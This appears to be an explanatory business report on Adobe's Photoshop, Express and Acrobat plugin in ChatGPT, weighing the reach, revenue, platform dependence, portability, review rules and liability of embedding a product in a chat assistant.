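Canva and Figma were both available in ChatGPT before Adobe, according to The Letter Two's *Adobe Puts Photoshop, Express, and Acrobat in ChatGPT*. Canva is the closer rival because, like Adobe Express, it is a design program built around templates, while Figma is mainly for designing apps and websites. A design from any of the three stays editable in the program that made it, but moving it to a competitor's program often means flattening it or rebuilding parts of it.

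For an existing design, the best plugin is usually the one from the company that already holds the file. A shop with all its flyers in Canva would gain little from moving one to Express just to change a price. For a new design, cost may matter more. Canva and Figma have free plans and charge for more advanced features, and Adobe's plugin is also free to start using. Before choosing, people can quickly compare control and editability by making the same small flyer in each program, moving one text box by hand and reopening the file the next day.

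### Recommended routes for six jobs

The number of files can matter as much as the type of edit. If adjusting one product photo by hand takes two minutes, adjusting 40 takes 80 minutes. With the plugin's batch skill, the user approves the first photo and then might spend ten seconds checking each of the other 39, or about six and a half minutes, plus the processing time. Correcting five photos by hand would add ten minutes.

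| Job | Recommended route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a napkin from a photo | Interactive editor, with a short prompt | The brush shows which object to remove, and the request is easy to say |
| Turning a photo into a watercolor | Prompt, using ChatGPT's own image editing | The whole picture changes, so there is nothing to select |
| Matching 40 product photos | Prompt to the Adobe plugin, with a pause after the first photo | One instruction covers the set, and the pause catches a bad setting early |
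| Correcting a price on a flyer | Prompt with the old and new price, or Adobe Express if the design is already saved there | The change is easy to state exactly; if only a JPEG is available, look for the editable file first |
| Redacting a contract | Acrobat on the user's own computer | One missed detail can defeat the purpose, and the original doesn't have to go through ChatGPT |
| Combining several photos in a printed advertisement | Photoshop | Layers and masks keep the parts movable, and the print shop may need an exact size and color profile |

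## Deciding whether to put a product inside a chat assistant

Adobe gives away part of its product inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI controls who sees it. This may suit Adobe, which has many other ways to sell Photoshop, but it may be a mistake for a small company whose only product is a photo editor. The decision depends on how many new customers a plugin brings, how much the free use costs, and how much control the company gives up.

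### What OpenAI offered in September 2026

At DevDay, OpenAI gave outside developers more ways to build inside ChatGPT and reach its users. Plugin extensions let developers add panels, file viewers and a sidebar entry for their plugin. 杨 reports that OpenAI is also changing how it ranks and recommends plugins in the directory and during conversations. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a photo editor to someone who uploads a dark product photo.

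OpenAI described the changes as a way for developers to launch products directly to its 1.2 billion weekly users. According to 張's *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* (2026), TechCrunch saw the changes as a plan to challenge Apple's App Store and Google Play by making ChatGPT the place where people find, open and use software. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) cited Adobe as an example of a company that would offer its software in ChatGPT.

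TechCrunch also noted that OpenAI had not announced a billing or revenue-sharing system like those of the app stores. Two other DevDay announcements involve payment, but neither provides payment to developers when someone uses a free plugin. OpenAI Marketplace lets eligible enterprise customers spend part of their existing OpenAI commitments on partners' software, and Adobe and Figma are among its first partners. "Sign in with ChatGPT" lets paying ChatGPT subscribers use their allowance in 16 partner tools, including the note-taking program Notion.

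### The case for embedding, checked against Adobe's results

The most obvious attraction is reach, but ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users include people who use it for recipes or homework. Adobe said in August that its plugin worked best in ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to InternetUA's *Adobe інтегрувала понад 70 своїх інструментів у ChatGPT* (2026). Those two products had just over 35 million weekly users in September, about 3% of the total. The plugin also runs in ordinary conversations, so its potential audience is larger. Still, a company should base its plans on the people who can use its best features and have a reason to.

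A plugin might also bring in new customers. Adobe has less to gain from this than a startup would because so many people already use its software. Its creative and productivity products passed 1 billion monthly users in the quarter that ended on 28 August 2026 (鲍, 2026, *Adobe三季度营收、利润双双超预期，AI驱动月活用户突破10亿，Q4指引不够“惊喜”*). Many ChatGPT users probably already have Acrobat on their computers.

Most of those billion people pay Adobe little or nothing. Adobe's two main customer groups brought in $6.56 billion in subscription revenue that quarter, or about $6.60 per monthly user over three months. That average is probably too high, because the revenue includes marketing software that the user count leaves out. Nordqvist (2026) also warns against treating the growing free audience as paying customers in *Adobe revenue rises 13% as its AI subscription business expands*.

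Adobe's results are consistent with the idea that free access leads to sales, but they don't prove it. Total revenue rose 13% to $6.76 billion. Subscription revenue from business professionals and consumers, the main audience for Acrobat and Express, rose 16% to $1.91 billion, while revenue from creative and marketing professionals rose 13% to $4.65 billion. 鲍 takes the difference in growth as a sign that Acrobat and Express are reaching more people.

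KSL's *Adobe beats third-quarter revenue estimates on AI product demand* credited the strong quarter to Adobe's AI products. Annualized recurring revenue from the products Adobe calls "AI-first" exceeded $650 million, up more than 150% from a year earlier. StockStory's *ADBE Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) put the company's total at $27.5 billion, so these products made up only about 2.4% of it.

None of these figures shows how much came from ChatGPT. The quarter ended about three weeks after the August plugin came out and a month before the interactive editors did, so its results can't show whether the editors increased sales.

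Adobe's shares fell about 2% after the announcement, mainly because the top of its revenue forecast for the next quarter only matched what analysts expected. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, fell from 36.3% to 34.8%. The plugin may not have contributed to either decline. But Steve Day, Adobe's interim finance chief, described free versions as a deliberate way to gain users, and a smaller company may not be able to wait as long for those users to start paying.

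The third attraction is that people can use a plugin at the moment they need it. Someone with a photo already in the chat doesn't have to find or download an editor. They do have to connect the plugin and approve its access the first time, and ChatGPT may be able to do the job with its own image model. Neither company appears to have published how often a suggestion leads to a finished edit.

Adobe also had a defensive reason to join, because Canva and Figma were already in ChatGPT. If Adobe had stayed out, someone asking ChatGPT for a flyer might have gotten used to Canva instead. A plugin that brings in few subscribers can still be worthwhile if losing those users would cost more than running it.

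### A conversion example

The table follows an imaginary company's plugin for one year. Apart from OpenAI's user figure, every number is an assumption.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI's figure | 1.2 billion |
| People who open the plugin during the year | 1% of users | 12 million |
| People who sign in to the company's service | 25% of those who open it | 3 million |
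| New subscribers | 2% of those who sign in | 60,000 |
| Revenue from new subscribers | $120 each | $7.2 million |
| Cost of running the tools | $0.20 per person who opens the plugin | −$2.4 million |
| Revenue lost to cancellations | 5% of those who open it already subscribe, and 2% of these cancel a $240 plan | −$2.88 million |
| **Net gain** | | **$1.92 million** |

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

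| Change | Net result |
|---|---|
| Twice as many people open the plugin | $3.84 million |
| The sign-in rate doubles to 50% | $9.12 million |
| The subscription rate doubles to 4% | $9.12 million |
| The running cost doubles to $0.40 | −$0.48 million |
| The cancellation rate doubles to 4% | −$0.96 million |
| The subscription rate halves to 1% | −$1.68 million |

Doubling the audience only doubles a small profit, because running costs and cancellations double too. Doubling the subscription rate makes the profit almost five times as large. Doubling the sign-in rate has the same effect in this calculation, but that rate can at most quadruple from the assumed value, to 100%. The subscription rate is much harder to guess and could easily be 0.2% or 5%, so it is the most important number to measure early. In this example, the company breaks even at a subscription rate of about 1.5%, and below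 that a larger audience increases the loss.

Some of the 60,000 subscribers might have signed up without the plugin. If half of them would have, the plugin adds $3.6 million in revenue and the company loses $1.68 million. To estimate the plugin's effect, the company can launch it in a few countries first and compare new subscriptions there with those in similar countries where it isn't available. Developers can choose the countries by listing them in the plugin's settings, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*.

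For a small company, $7.2 million could be a good year's growth, but it is less than 0.03% of Adobe's recurring revenue. To raise that revenue by 1%, Adobe would need about 2.3 million new subscribers at $120 each, or roughly three-quarters of everyone who signs in. Unless its actual rates are far better than these, Adobe is probably in ChatGPT mainly to keep existing customers and hold off competitors.

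OpenAI's rules also make the subscription rate harder to raise. Under its *Plugin guidelines*, a plugin must not show subscription plans, start a subscription or promote an upgrade. It may explain that a feature needs a different plan and link to a page of information, but not to a checkout. The company therefore has to sell subscriptions outside ChatGPT. This makes sign-ins more valuable, because the company may be able to contact account holders later. Adobe encourages people to sign in by reserving storage and generative features for account holders.

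### The case against embedding

A company that joins ChatGPT depends on OpenAI to show its plugin to users. Under its *App Developer Terms* (2025), OpenAI guarantees no particular ranking or visibility, including in ChatGPT's suggestions, and can remove an app at any time for any reason, though developers can appeal. The company also faces plenty of competition. 張 reports that OpenAI's Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins.

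Developers have few ways to improve their plugin's placement. Plugins that are useful and satisfy users may qualify for better placement or suggestions, but OpenAI does not explain in its guidelines how it measures usefulness or satisfaction. Developers can't tell the model to prefer their plugin, name a tool "best" or run ads inside the plugin. These rules at least protect small companies from larger rivals who might use the same tactics.

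OpenAI also learns more about the customer than the developer does. Under OpenAI's published developer terms, a developer may use a request from ChatGPT only to carry it out or to comply with the law. OpenAI receives a license to use the developer's responses and, depending on its agreement with the user, may use them to improve its own services. If people often give up on an edit, OpenAI has the conversation that might explain why, while the developer has only the tool calls. Adobe is large enough to have negotiated different terms, but neither company has announced any.

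Free use could also replace subscriptions. Someone who pays for Photoshop just to crop and brighten photos might cancel after finding both features in ChatGPT. The 13% growth in revenue from creative and marketing professionals shows no sign of this, even though Adobe's free ChatGPT apps had been out for more than eight months. But many people subscribe for a year at a time, so some cancellations may come later, and growth elsewhere could hide others.

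The usual defense is to make the free version worse, but OpenAI limits this. A feature in the plugin must not be worse than the same feature on the company's own website or in its app. For example, a photo company could leave layers out of its plugin, but it could not offer blurrier crops there to push people toward a paid plan.

Finally, OpenAI makes competing products. At DevDay it introduced its own programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which Shipper says are meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Notion was also a launch partner for "Sign in with ChatGPT", so partnering with OpenAI offers little protection from competition.

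OpenAI's programs have a technical advantage too. When Shipper's Dot edited a Google Docs document through a browser, the edits appeared very slowly, but documents in OpenAI's own program did not lag. Adobe's Express and Acrobat are probably more exposed than Photoshop, because people also use them to make presentations and work on documents.

A plugin with a single feature also risks being made redundant by ChatGPT itself. If ChatGPT gets a good background remover, a plugin that only removes backgrounds could lose its users. It might also lose its place in the directory, because OpenAI requires plugins to offer something that its products can't already do.

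### Adobe's spread across several assistants

Adobe's best protection against these risks is that it also offers tools in Claude, Copilot, Slack and Gemini. It could still reach users there if OpenAI dropped Adobe's plugin or favored Canva.

With MCP, a company can reuse its interface as well as its tools, since OpenAI says an interface that follows the MCP Apps standard can run in other compatible assistants. ChatGPT's extra functions don't carry over, so developers should keep the code for them separate. OpenAI also accepts plugins in a portable package format that keeps OpenAI's settings separate.

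However, if nearly all of a plugin's users come from ChatGPT, a working version in Claude won't quickly attract as many. MCP makes Adobe less dependent on OpenAI, but it gives Adobe no advantage over Canva and Figma, which benefit from the same open standard.

Offering a product in several assistants can also bring conflicting obligations. As of July 2025, Microsoft's *AI Plugin Agreement* required companies to give Microsoft content at least as complete and current as the content they gave comparable AI services, including ChatGPT. OpenAI instead compares a plugin with the developer's own website or app. A company bound by both rules would find it hard to give one assistant a better version. Microsoft's clause refers to content, so it is unclear how far it would apply to editing tools.

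Adobe has the resources to test and support its tools in five places. A company with ten employees should probably start with the assistant its customers use most, but build on the open standard from the beginning.

### What an editor adds to a tool call

When ChatGPT calls a tool and shows only the finished picture, the user may not notice or care that Photoshop made the change, so OpenAI could switch to another company's tool without much complaint. With an interactive editor, people can see whose product they are using, learn its controls and fix an almost-right result instead of giving up.

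This makes the partner somewhat harder to replace, but a competitor can copy a brightness slider in a few days. OpenAI also advises developers to make their tools work without an interface, because not every program can display one. A Dot that prepares 40 product photos overnight may not need to open Adobe's editor, and so would not benefit from its familiar controls.

Saved work gives people a better reason to come back. A yoga studio with its flyer in Adobe Express will probably return there next month, but if it had only downloaded a JPEG, it could use any editor next time. The editor is most valuable to the company when it leads people to create an account and save files they will need again.

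Offering an editor may have become easier recently. In August 2026, OpenAI strongly discouraged developers from embedding other web pages in their plugins and warned that it often didn't approve such plugins for wide distribution. By October, its guidelines allowed companies to embed pages from their own domain, including complete existing editors. Companies still have to justify each page, and the review may take longer. A company with a web editor may therefore be able to reuse it, although it may have to adapt a screen designed for a full browser window to fit beside a chat.

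### Earlier ways to extend ChatGPT

OpenAI has changed its system for outside software several times, so a company should expect to rebuild its plugin at some point.

| System | What developers could offer | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins (2023) | Outside tools that ChatGPT could call | OpenAI closed the system in 2024 |
| Custom GPTs (2023) | Versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and connections | Still available in November 2026 |
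| Apps (2025) | Tools with an interface inside the conversation | Now form part of the new plugins |
| Plugin extensions (2026) | Sidebar entries, working panels and file viewers | Too new to judge |

Today's plugins share a name with the 2023 system but work differently. Willison, a programmer who took live notes on OpenAI's October 2025 developer conference, noticed that the company didn't mention the original plugins when it introduced apps. Custom GPTs have lasted longer, and OpenAI still covers them in its terms. They are a good way to share instructions, but a company with a full photo editor needs more.

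The 2025 apps brought working interfaces into the chat, but Adobe's three lasted only eight months before the single plugin replaced them.

OpenAI has also been slow to add ways to make money inside ChatGPT. Willison noted that it was building login and monetization into the 2025 apps, but in October 2026 plugins could still sell only physical goods. A company that sells software subscriptions should assume no income from sales inside ChatGPT until OpenAI changes this rule.

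The main improvement since 2023 is that MCP is portable. OpenAI still decides how long its current system lasts, but a company could keep its server and much of its interface if that system closed. ChatGPT also has a much larger audience now, and its suggestions may help people find plugins they wouldn't have searched for.

### Review, data and responsibility for a faulty edit

A company has to verify its identity and pass automated checks before publishing a plugin that connects to its tools through MCP. It also submits a video, five examples of tasks the plugin should complete and three requests it should not fulfill. For a photo editor, one such request might be to open pictures from someone else's account. If the plugin requires users to sign in, OpenAI's reviewers need a test account with sample files.

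After publication, OpenAI still scans the company's server every day and may hold back new or changed tools until they pass, so announcing a launch date before approval is risky. Plugins must also work on computers and phones. Adobe's August plugin launched only on the web and in the desktop app, so OpenAI may not enforce this rule strictly, but a smaller company can't count on the same treatment.

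OpenAI's rules on sensitive data could be a problem for document editors. They bar plugins from collecting or processing payment card data, protected health information or government ID numbers. Yet OpenAI's own sample prompt for the Adobe plugin is a request to redact Social Security numbers, which is difficult to do without processing them. Any company whose customers edit contracts, tax forms or medical reports should ask OpenAI to explain in writing what the rule allows.

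OpenAI accepts very little responsibility when an edit goes wrong. Suppose the photographer from the contract example asks for a redaction, the software misses a bank account number, and someone misuses it. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), people use outside apps at their own risk and are responsible for the actions they take with them. OpenAI also states that it doesn't verify these apps, so passing its review doesn't guarantee quality.

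Under the developer terms, the company that made the app is solely responsible for it and must cover OpenAI's losses and legal costs if someone sues OpenAI over it. OpenAI caps its own liability to that company at $100, as far as the law allows. The photographer's best chance of compensation would therefore probably be a claim against Adobe, whose own terms may limit what it pays.

Responsibility is less clear when the language model makes the mistake. For example, ChatGPT might send Adobe's software a request to brighten the wrong photo, and the software might carry it out correctly. The developer must cover OpenAI's costs for any claim "relating to" its app, which could include this case. A record of the tool call would show what happened, but the terms also limit how developers may store requests. Before a dispute arises, a company should ask a lawyer how long it can keep these records.

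### Questions to settle before building

1. **Which job will the plugin do better than ChatGPT alone?** If the company can't name one and demonstrate it, users have little reason to install the plugin.
2. **How many likely customers can actually use it?** Count people by device, language and ChatGPT product, and leave out those who already subscribe.
3. **What subscription rate would cover the costs?** Include running costs, support, cancellations and people who would have subscribed anyway.
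4. **Which features will be free, and which will need an account?** People should be able to finish something useful before they have to sign in, and have a good reason to sign in afterward.
5. **Does the job need an editor?** If people rarely correct the result by hand, a tool call may be enough.
6. **How much of the work could the company reuse in another assistant?** A small working test in a second assistant is better evidence than a promise of compatibility.
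7. **Do customers' files contain data that OpenAI forbids plugins to process?** Check real documents, not just the samples prepared for the review.
8. **Who will help a customer after a bad edit?** That person needs to know which records exist and whether the company will offer a refund or compensation.
9. **Could the business survive if OpenAI removed the plugin next month?** If not, it should build up direct sales or another assistant first.
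10. **What result would make the company stop?** Setting a deadline and a minimum number of new subscribers before launch makes it harder to keep a failing plugin going just because many people use it for free.
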